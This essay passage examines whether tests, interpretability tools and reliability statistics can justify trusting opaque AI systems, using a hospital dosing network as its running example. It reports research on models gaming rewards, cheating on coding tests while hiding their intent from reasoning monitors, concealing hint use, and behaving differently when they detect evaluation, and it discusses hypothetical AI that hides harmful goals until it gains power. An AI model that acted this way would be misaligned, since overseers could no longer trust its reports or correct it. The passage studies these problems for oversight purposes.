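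He also built a small language model that always behaved one way when told it was being evaluated and another way when told it was in use. This shows that such systems can exist, but not how often they arise by accident.

Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that tests are useless, that benchmarks are flawed by design or that good behaviour is a sign of deception. A failed test still reveals a fault, and a passed one rules out every system that would certainly have failed it. The theorem also gives no probabilities. The regulator may be unable to distinguish A from B in his trial and still have good reason to think A far more likely, perhaps because nothing in the company's training data would have produced B's strange rule. But that confidence would come from what he knows about the training, not from the trial results.

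### Rice's theorem

Another impossibility result applies even when people can read a program's entire code. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

To see why, imagine an inspection program that could read any other program and determine whether it would ever recommend more than 5 milligrams. Someone could then take any program P and write a new one that runs P and, if P ever finishes, recommends 50 milligrams. The new program recommends more than 5 milligrams exactly when P finishes, so the inspection program could determine, for every P, whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

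It may still be possible to settle the question for a particular program. A program whose only instruction is "recommend 4 milligrams" obviously never recommends more than 5. The dosing network carries out a fixed number of calculations and always finishes, so the construction with P doesn't apply to it. The obstacle to checking a large network is the time it would take. Regulators don't need a method that works for every program, since they can refuse to approve any program for which their checker can't settle the question.

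Rice's theorem is more relevant to AI systems that write and run programs of any length, because such a system could produce programs that nobody can analyse. A developer could reduce the problem by letting the system run only programs that a checker has passed, although the checker would also reject some harmless ones. The theorem isn't a reason to prefer inspection over testing, because it applies even to an inspector who has all the code.

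### Two arguments for looking inside

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is necessary for trust, and therefore for judging that an AI system is trustworthy. Fan, replying to Baron, similarly made understanding a condition of trust. Von Eschenbach thinks the question becomes more urgent as people hand over decisions about health and security to AI.

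One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Von Eschenbach notes that other researchers disputed this but raised other serious concerns, which they couldn't resolve because the program wasn't transparent enough. Much of that opacity came from the company's secrecy, so the case is less relevant to systems like the dosing network, which even its own engineers can't follow.

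Von Eschenbach doesn't expect explanation tools to solve the problem, because a system that has them is still opaque to most people. He recommends improving the whole arrangement of people, institutions and technology around the system. The doctor could then rely on an auditor who understands the network, even if she doesn't. But if the auditor can't understand it either, nobody in the arrangement has the transparency that trust is supposed to require. Von Eschenbach then has to say that careful institutions can make up for the lack of transparency, which weakens the claim that trust requires it.

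In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three forms of transparency and argues that a person can have any one of them without the others.

| Form of transparency | What the person knows | Fault it might reveal in the dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The general rule that turns inputs into outputs | The dose depends on the hour of a blood test |
| Structural | How the code carries out that rule | A library function handles missing blood tests in a way the engineers didn't expect |
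| Run | What happened in one run, on particular hardware and data | A storage fault has changed some of the parameters |

The dosing company's engineers can trace every multiplication behind a single dose but don't know the general rule, so they lack functional transparency. Creel finds a similar gap in climate models, where programmers add fixes that make a model work but have no basis in the science. After enough of these fixes, even skilled users may not know what procedure the model as a whole follows.

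Her example of a structural problem comes from cosmology. Scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages, got different results, and discovered previously unknown coding errors. Errors in a single run can come from hardware. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and a scientist who looked only at the code would never find the cause.

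Creel's division helps because the regulator and the hospital need different kinds of transparency, and neither has to understand everything about the network. The regulator mostly needs functional transparency, to judge whether training produced the intended system. Run transparency is much easier to get, and the hospital needs it to find out whether this morning's dose came from the approved parameters and a correctly entered weight.

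Creel also gives a case where a record of performance is an especially weak reason to trust a system. At the Large Hadron Collider, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. If a learned system threw away signs of new physics, physicists would never see the evidence of its mistake. Some of them therefore want to know what criteria such a system uses.

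### What current methods can see

LIME, a widely used explanation method, works only from a network's inputs and outputs. It makes many small changes to a patient's record, runs the network on each version, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The doctor then sees the few entries that seem to matter most for records similar to this patient's, such as "low kidney function, recent bleed". Creel counts this as useful, partial transparency, but points out that the network itself never builds such a sum. LIME's explanation therefore describes how the network behaves on similar records, not the process that produces that behaviour.

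In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call such explanations correlational and prefer mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal calculations that cause an output. One of its techniques is activation patching. An engineer could run the dosing network on the same patient with and without a study number, record the internal activity each time, and copy the activity of a few artificial neurons from one run into the other. If the dose changes to match the run they were copied from, those neurons carry information about the study number that affects the dose.

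This technique still requires the engineer to suspect the study number, but other methods can reveal dependences that nobody suspected. Creel describes how Google researchers repeatedly modified an image of random noise to increase a network's confidence that it showed a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers concluded that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They would have been unlikely to guess this from the network's correct classifications. An engineer might similarly search for the records that get the lowest doses and notice that they all have study numbers.

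Santos-Grueiro argues for looking inside systems because two of them can give the same outputs by different internal steps. While handling an 80-kilogram patient, B might still check whether the patient weighs less than 40 kilograms, and detecting that check could reveal the difference even if the trial included no light patients. He adds that current tools may not be good enough for firm guarantees, and that researchers still have to show that a particular internal pattern corresponds to reliably good behaviour.

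Interpretability research has made progress on language models, but its coverage is patchy. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model reached some of its answers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace covers only one answer and leaves out part of the calculation.

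Researchers disagree about how far interpretability will go. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. It reports that Google DeepMind had given this work lower priority, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. "Failed" seems too strong, given the traces that Lindsey's team published, but an overseer can't yet use such methods to certify a whole system. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* makes a narrower criticism. It disputes that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, a view its author once held.

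### Reading a system's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the company replaces its network with a language model that writes a page about each patient and then recommends a dose. The doctor could read the page and object if it confused two drugs. But the page may leave out what determined the dose.

Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations omit influences on their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

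Newer models trained to reason at length are better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but they don't do so reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. They also trained models in six settings where exploiting a loophole earned a reward. The models learned to exploit it more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

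Written reasoning can still be very useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitoring model that read this model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. But when the researchers trained the original model to avoid reasoning that revealed cheating, it continued to cheat and learned to leave its intentions out of the text.

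These results are compatible, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas a long programming task is hard to complete without notes. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task. If they are right, monitoring that reasoning is more promising for complicated plans than for a dose, which a model could choose without writing anything.

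Researchers call a system monitorable to the extent that someone who reads its reasoning can predict or detect what it does. Monitorability can change between versions, since further training can alter what a model writes down. A hospital that relied on reading the reasoning would therefore have to measure monitorability again after each update, just as it would have to test the doses again.

Critics of explanation reply that an explanation is one more output that someone has to trust. Written reasoning comes from the system under examination, while LIME and activation patching are tools that may themselves mislead. For example, Lindsey's team found that their model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

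This reply shows that explanations need testing, but it doesn't make them worthless. Lindsey's team could find the mismatch because they had a second source of evidence about the same calculation. Researchers can also plant a fault in a network and see whether a tool finds it, as some auditing experiments have done, but they then have to assume that the tool works on natural faults too. A regulator with inside access therefore still has to rely on past performance, but he also has evidence that is less likely to fail for the same reason as his trial.

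### Arvan and Yampolskiy

The second camp thinks these methods cannot justify either the design assumption or the persistence assumption for a highly capable system. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues this in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, which summarises a longer academic paper.

Arvan begins with the number of situations a language model could be used in, since people can type almost anything into it and developers can connect it to almost anything. The number of functions it might have learned is therefore, for practical purposes, infinite. Researchers can observe its outputs or internal activity in only a tiny fraction of those situations.

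He compares two functions. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything observed before that date fitted both functions. The date has now passed, but the same argument works with a later one. Giving the system a better goal doesn't help, because it may have learned a distorted version of "do what is best for humanity" that looks the same in every test.

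The argument that outward behaviour is not enough resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Emeralds first examined after that time will be green if the first description holds and blue if the second does, and the observations alone support both equally.

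Arvan adds two points that do not apply to emeralds. First, no language model has ever had power over humanity, and tests can only simulate that power, so no safety test has shown how a model would behave with it. Second, a system that reasons strategically towards a bad goal has a reason to hide the goal until hiding is no longer necessary. On this view, a good system and a dangerous one that plans well would both be expected to have spotless records. Arvan concludes that people can make AI systems behave acceptably only as they do with each other, through police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

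The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similarly bleak conclusion in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that advanced systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people won't understand some of the accurate explanations they do get. If a decision depends on thousands of factors, a full explanation is too much for a person to take in, and cutting it to five factors makes it easier to follow but less accurate.

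Yampolskiy (2020), in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. A person who could always predict the system's actions could choose the same actions herself. She would then be as capable as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter.

This argument is sound for specific actions, but people often need to predict something less specific. A beginner can't predict a chess program's moves, yet can confidently predict that it will beat her. Engineers who prove that a network never recommends more than 5 milligrams don't need to predict any particular dose. Explanations can be less specific too. "The dose does not depend on the study number" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it could be true, easy to understand and what the regulator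 wants to know.

But the beginner's prediction relies on knowing that the program aims to win. Yampolskiy's argument is more worrying when combined with Arvan's, because someone who knows neither a system's goals nor its likely methods has little basis for predicting even the general outcome.

### Emeralds and people

The obvious reply to Arvan's logical argument is that it would rule out all learning from experience. Bread has nourished people until now, which fits both "bread nourishes" and "bread nourishes until next Tuesday", yet people still expect it to nourish them next Wednesday.

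Part of the mistake is to judge how probable misalignment is by counting the ways it could happen. Arvan holds that misalignment is always far more likely than alignment, because infinitely many bad functions fit the evidence for each good one. But infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability. If the regulator gives the most likely hidden switch a chance of 1 in 2,000, the next 1 in 4,000, the next 1 in 8,000 and so on for ever, the chances add up to only 1 in 1,000.

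The evidence doesn't change that figure. If a system with a hidden switch and one without would both have produced the same test results, then

P(switch | results) / P(no switch | results) = P(switch) / P(no switch).

The regulator's odds after the tests are the same as before. This counts against Arvan, since the tests don't make a switch more likely, but it also counts against anyone who thinks that passing more of the same tests makes a switch less likely. Whether the regulator's odds are justified therefore depends on whether he had good grounds for his initial 1 in 1,000.

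He has excellent grounds for bread and emeralds, because nobody knows of anything that would make them change on a given date. He also has decent grounds for a dosing network that never receives the date as an input. Its parameters stay fixed between updates, so a switch would need a signal to trigger it. Arvan speaks of concepts a model "may learn later", but a system with fixed parameters and no memory can learn later only from an update or from its input, and the hospital can monitor both. He has much weaker grounds for a language model that keeps notes and reads the news.

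Arvan's problem also arises when people rely on each other. A friend might be honest only until she inherits a fortune. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* suggests that people have the advantage of being able to explain their decisions, but their explanations can be as unreliable as a language model's. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

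Arvan's own remedy also depends on induction. Police deter crime only if people keep responding to punishment roughly as they have before. If past behaviour were no guide to what a system will do, nobody could know that deterrence would work on it either.

### When the system can respond to the test

The comparison with bread and emeralds fails for a system that can respond to being tested, because bread and emeralds can't. A restaurant may clean its kitchen because an inspector is coming, so even a hundred announced inspections are weak evidence of how clean it is on other days. The regulator now knows of a reason why a system might behave differently when tested, so he can't dismiss that possibility as he dismisses the possibility that bread will stop nourishing people. The concern is also practical, since researchers have found that some language models can often tell tests from ordinary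 use.

Inspectors deal with restaurants by arriving unannounced, and Santos-Grueiro gives a mathematical version of that solution. A system can behave differently in tests only if something it observes differs between tests and use. Let I be the information that its observations carry about which of the two it is in, assuming that both are equally likely beforehand. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any kind of behaviour between tests and use. Then

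V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.005, measured in natural units, V is at most 0.1. So if the system gave a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of tests, it would give one in at most 11 per cent of real cases. The regulator would want a much tighter limit, but to limit the difference to a tenth of a percentage point, he would have to reduce I to 0.0000005, which means making tests and real cases almost perfectly alike.

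He would also have to know what the system can detect. Removing the study number is easy, but other entries may still identify trial patients. It is encouraging if human experts can't tell trial records from ordinary ones, but the network may detect a pattern they miss. The best approach is to run the tests on real cases during ordinary use, so there is nothing to detect. A pharmacist could secretly select some of each day's recommendations and review them thoroughly after the system has produced them.

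So the reply from induction partly succeeds. It works against switches that nobody has any reason to expect, and against a system that responds to tests, to the extent that overseers can hide the tests. It is much weaker where nobody can create the dangerous situation safely or disguise it, as with control over a country's electricity. Operators could hand over one power station at a time and watch what happens, but a system that would misbehave only with control of the whole grid would behave well at every earlier stage.

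People present the same difficulty, but more is known about them. An employer hiring a manager knows from long experience what tends to tempt people, and that most find it hard to keep up a pretence for years. Much less is known about AI systems, and one version may be a poor guide to the next. Even so, most countries don't rely on a person's good record when that person gains great power for the first time. They limit terms of office, divide authority and let courts overrule presidents. Arvan's argument is more convincing as a reason to limit what an AI system controls than as a proof that nobody can rely on one. A hospital, for example, can use a few lines of ordinary code to block any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the network has learned.

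## How much a run of tests without failure can show

Baron and Shen think a good enough record can justify relying on an opaque system, and Arvan thinks no record can. Reliability statisticians have worked out what a record without failures shows in the best case, when the test patients resemble the real ones and the system stays the same. Such a record shows quite a lot if the hospital can tolerate one failure in a few thousand doses, but almost nothing if it can tolerate only one in a billion.

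### The rule of three

Suppose the regulator tests the dosing system on n patients and finds no harmful dose. Let p be the system's failure rate, the probability that it recommends a harmful dose for a patient picked at random. Each dose is then acceptable with probability 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, all n doses are acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The regulator can work out which failure rate would give a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

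(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a system passes n tests without a failure, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. They call this the rule of three. The probability that the rate is below 3/n may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the regulator had reason to believe before the tests.

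After 10,000 dose recommendations without a failure, the bound is 0.03 per cent, or three harmful doses in 10,000. A hospital that gives 200 doses a day could still be giving up to about 22 harmful ones a year. If the regulator had found one harmful dose in the 10,000, the bound would rise only to about 0.047 per cent.

The rule also requires that his reviewers recognise every harmful dose. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.06 per cent. And if he tested 1,000 patients on ten days each, a fault that affected a patient one day would probably affect her again the next. In the worst case he has only 1,000 independent tests, and the bound is 0.3 per cent.

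### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known reliability target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. The need for such a strict target is clearer for a fleet than for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the target would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

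By the rule of three, showing that the system met the target would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a single copy that just met this target would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

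Engineers have tried to shorten the testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement, but the returns diminish. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

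Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails with probability p and they fail independently, the system fails with probability of about 3p², so three programs that each fail once in a million runs would together fail about three times in a trillion. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

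Two systems can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are harder than others, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Suppose two companies' dosing networks each fail for 1 per cent of patients, all of them among the 10 per cent with complicated conditions. Each network then fails for 10 per cent of that group. Even if the networks fail independently within the group, both will fail for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of all patients. That is ten times the 0.01 per cent obtained by multiplying the overall failure rates. Networks trained on the same records would probably fail together even more often.

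Fast testing works better for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day, and a computer could test an input in a tenth of a second, testing to even their target would take only about 1.3 years. The dosing network is this kind of system. But fast runs wouldn't show whether each dose was right. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", whatever decides whether an output is correct.

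They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. How much a tester can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

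Aviation regulators largely dealt with the problem by checking how manufacturers develop software instead of demanding proof of a failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under the main standard. That record is impressive, but it excludes cases where the software did what its designers specified and the specification was wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as it was designed to do. The record also took decades of flying to accumulate, so the people who approved the first such systems had to assume that checking the development process was enough.

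### An even chance of another clean run

A doctor may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer that question with Bayes' theorem, which shows how to update a belief given new evidence.

Let λ be the average number of failures per hour. The assessor begins with a *prior*, which is how likely he thinks each value of λ is before the tests. Suppose he has no idea and uses a uniform prior, which treats every value as equally likely. He then watches the system run for t hours without failure, which happens with probability e^(−λt) if the rate is λ. Using Bayes' theorem, he weights each rate by that probability, so high rates lose most of their weight. To make the weights add up to 1, he multiplies them by t, which gives t × e^(−λt).

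For any given rate, the probability of surviving another s hours is e^(−λs). Averaging this over his updated beliefs gives

∫ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. If s equals t, the answer is one half. So after 1,000 hours without failure, he should expect only an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of another 100 hours is about 91 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent.

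This is consistent with the rule of three. With the same uniform prior, the assessor should be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 3/t. At a rate of 3/t, the system would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving another t hours, while at a rate close to zero it would almost certainly survive. Averaged over all the rates, the chance is 50 per cent.

To get a better prediction from the same tests, an assessor has to start with a more favourable prior. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to give it an even chance of surviving a million must essentially have believed beforehand that it could last that long. The developer's history may not justify such a belief. If a company has built ten systems and all were reliable enough, an assessor who starts with no idea of its success rate should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance, or about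 92 per cent, of being reliable enough too. That is reassuring for an ordinary product, but far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

### Taking the worst case over the priors

The uniform prior is convenient, but few assessors could justify treating every failure rate as equally likely. With conservative Bayesian inference, assessors need to state only the beliefs they can defend. They then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and use the one that gives the worst prediction.

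Suppose a regulator is assessing the older, written dosing program and can defend only the belief that there is a 90 per cent chance it has no faults at all. He doesn't know how to spread the other 10 per cent over the possible failure rates. The program then gives 10,000 acceptable doses. If he put the 10 per cent on a failure rate of 1 in 100, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If he put it on 1 in a billion, the next 10,000 doses would almost certainly be fine. The most damaging choice lies in between, at about 7 in 100,000. A program with that failure rate would pass a run of 10,000 about 49 per cent of the time, often enough to survive the tests and often fail later. The probability that the next 10,000 doses are also acceptable is then

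(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487²) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) ≈ 0.97.

The top of the fraction is the chance of passing both runs, and the bottom is the chance of passing the first. No other way of spreading the 10 per cent gives a lower figure. If the regulator could defend only a 50 per cent chance that the program was faultless, the guaranteed figure would fall to 83 per cent, or to 48 per cent if the regulator could defend only a 10 per cent chance.

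This kind of prior is much harder to defend for the network. A short written program may well have no faults, and a proof or careful inspection can support that belief. Nobody expects a trained network to be right about every possible patient, so the regulator has to start with beliefs about how often it fails.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for this situation. Earlier researchers had solved mainly special cases. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and gives a probability to each, and the formula finds the worst prior that fits those probabilities. It also covers tests in which the software sometimes failed.

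In one example, an assessor wants to claim a chance of about 99 per cent that the next 46 uses will all succeed. With a uniform prior, he needs 4,602 tests without failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the rest of the prior left open, he needs 46,861 tests. The exact shape of the uniform prior, which nobody had defended, had therefore reduced the required testing by about nine-tenths.

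A single failure can matter even more. It raises the number of tests needed from 4,602 to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the conservative one. But if the assessor had drawn his upper dividing line at 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, no number of successes after one failure would be enough. Under the worst-case prior, his belief in a very low failure rate becomes a belief in a rate of exactly zero, which the failure has disproved. His belief in the middle range all falls at the top of that range, 1 in 4,000, where the chance of 46 successes is slightly below the 99.01 per cent he needs.

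This may seem absurdly strict, since the software could have succeeded a million times in between. Salako and Muhammad reply that the method only shows how little the assessor could defend. That is a good reason to use the method as a check, but it doesn't make every worst case plausible. The regulator could treat a large gap between the two answers as a sign that he needs better evidence about how the company built the network.

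Once a learned system has been retrained to correct a failure, its earlier successes may also no longer be good evidence that it works. A programmer who fixes one line has some reason to think that the rest of the program works as before. But if the company retrains its network to correct one patient's dose, thousands of other doses may change.

### Certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality

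Levy and Perl's paper proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems. Public authorities would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then test the system to show that it stays below that rate. Separating the two steps is useful because the company that makes a braking system should not decide how often the system may fail to detect a pedestrian.

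For the second step, they use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. To test a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, for example, RoMA would start with a photograph the network classifies correctly and make many small random changes to it, such as adding glare. It would record the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer after each change, then fit a bell curve to the results and use the curve to estimate how often such a change would cause an error. gRoMA averages these estimates over many photographs and calculates a margin of error for the average, using an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963.

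Hoeffding's inequality applies to any n independent measurements that lie between 0 and 1. The probability that their true average exceeds the measured average by m or more is at most e^(−2nm²). Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

m = √(ln 20 / 2n).

The inequality also applies to passes and failures, if a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. For 10,000 tests without failure, m is about 0.012, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1.2 per cent. This bound is correct, but it is 40 times weaker than the 0.03 per cent given by the rule of three, which is also correct.

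The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every kind of measurement, including coin tosses. The share of heads in 10,000 tosses typically misses one half by about half a percentage point. When failures happen only three times in 10,000, the measured rate typically misses the true one by less than two hundredths of a percentage point. The rule of three takes advantage of this, but Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1. Halving Hoeffding's margin also takes four times as many tests, while halving the rule of three's takes only twice as many. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to 0.03 per cent would take more than 16 million tests.

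Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bounds are "notoriously conservative" and that developers might have to abandon safe systems as a result. They also suggest using the inequality to plan tests for a failure rate of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence. This requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ measurements, which would take about 73,000 years at a million a second. If each test simply passes or fails, the exact calculation requires about 4.6 billion tests without a failure, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. RoMA's estimates aren't simple passes and failures, so the exact calculation isn't directly available for them, but the comparison shows how much the choice of inequality can affect the number of tests required.

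Unlike an overcautious margin, the bell curve may understate the risk, because the errors that matter are in its far tail, where there are few or no measurements to check it. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations on small aircraft networks. An error of that size is small for ordinary purposes but would be far larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. They also report that results for language models often don't fit a bell curve when the changes are small spelling mistakes. Since gRoMA starts only from photographs the network gets right, its average leaves out pedestrians the network misses in the original picture. Their braking example describes how certification would work but gives no measured results.

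### Which cases to test

All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the same mix as the real ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example of what happens when they don't. A classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of cats to dogs at about four to three, the right figure is 90.7 per cent. Both testers measured correctly, and more photographs in the same proportions wouldn't have helped.

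His remedy is to describe the conditions in which a system will work and estimate how often each occurs. For an automatic train, these would include the weather, the curves in the track, the signals and the people near the line. Testers would then draw test cases in those proportions, or reweight existing results to match them. Since many conditions depend on each other, as snow depends on temperature, he develops a way to calculate their combined probabilities from fewer estimates.

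An average over representative tests can still hide a group for which the system does badly, as in the generality problem. Wiesbrock imagines a requirement that a train miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. A system might miss people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the system roughly meets the requirement while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. He concludes that testers must check the requirement for each group separately.

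That increases the number of tests needed. If 100 of the regulator's 10,000 test patients have failing kidneys and none of the tests fail, he can conclude only that the failure rate for those patients is below about 3 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent for all patients. He would need to test 10,000 patients with failing kidneys to get the 0.03 per cent bound for them too.

Wiesbrock proposes that testers keep dividing the cases into smaller groups until the failure rate is about the same throughout each group. He admits that this is hardly possible in practice. For the dosing network, testers would have to think of grouping patients by the hour of their blood test.

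Choosing among systems can also make a sample misleading. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of the network, each with a failure rate that gives it only a 5 per cent chance of passing the trial. If each version has its own independent trial, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. A regulator who sees only the successful trial will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. He needs to know how many versions the company tried, or to test the chosen one again on new patients.

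### Rare triggers

A fault that occurs on one input in ten million has about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. This is consistent with the rule of three, since one in ten million is far below its bound of three in 10,000. But if hospitals around the world used the network for 50 million doses a year, the fault would affect about five of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly it harms those patients, and a bound on the failure rate doesn't limit the harm from each failure.

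Engineers can often rule out rare failures in physical structures because the effects of a load change fairly smoothly as it increases. If a bridge holds 40 tonnes, it will normally hold 30, so a single test with a heavy load covers many lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning usually doesn't apply to software, where a particular combination of ordinary inputs can cause a failure. Networks respond smoothly to many changes, but not reliably enough for the regulator to count on it.

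The frequency of a trigger can also change suddenly. An odd sequence of words that makes a language model give dangerous instructions might almost never occur in ordinary conversation. But once someone publishes it, anyone who wants those instructions can use it every time. Even a very large random sample of last month's conversations would not show that this was coming. A random sample of test cases also doesn't help if the system can tell tests from use, which is the case Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers.

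### The same score from different networks

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, showed that systems with equally good test results can still differ greatly in how they handle other inputs. Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describes 50 image classifiers trained in the same way except for the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on pixelated ones. Neither the training nor the ordinary test determined how the classifiers would handle pixelated photographs, so their accuracy on them depended on the random numbers.

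D'Amour's team found a similar problem in networks that predicted kidney injury from hospital records. The networks performed about equally well on ordinary records, but when the researchers altered the recorded times of day, which should have had little medical importance, the networks' predictions changed by different amounts. A regulator with only the ordinary test results couldn't have told which network depended most on the time of day.

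Those networks were small by current standards, and each did a single task. Later work was more encouraging about average accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers. All of them lost accuracy on new kinds of pictures, but those that did better on the original test usually did better on the new pictures too. The pattern was weaker for some artificially damaged images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. So a good test score is often a sound reason to choose one system over another, but it may not show how well that system will do at a new hospital.

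Current language models can also be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Levy and Perl cite a 2025 study by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues, in which small changes in wording or format made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. If a safety test uses one wording for each request, a run without failures mostly shows how the model responds to those wordings.

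### What counts as a success

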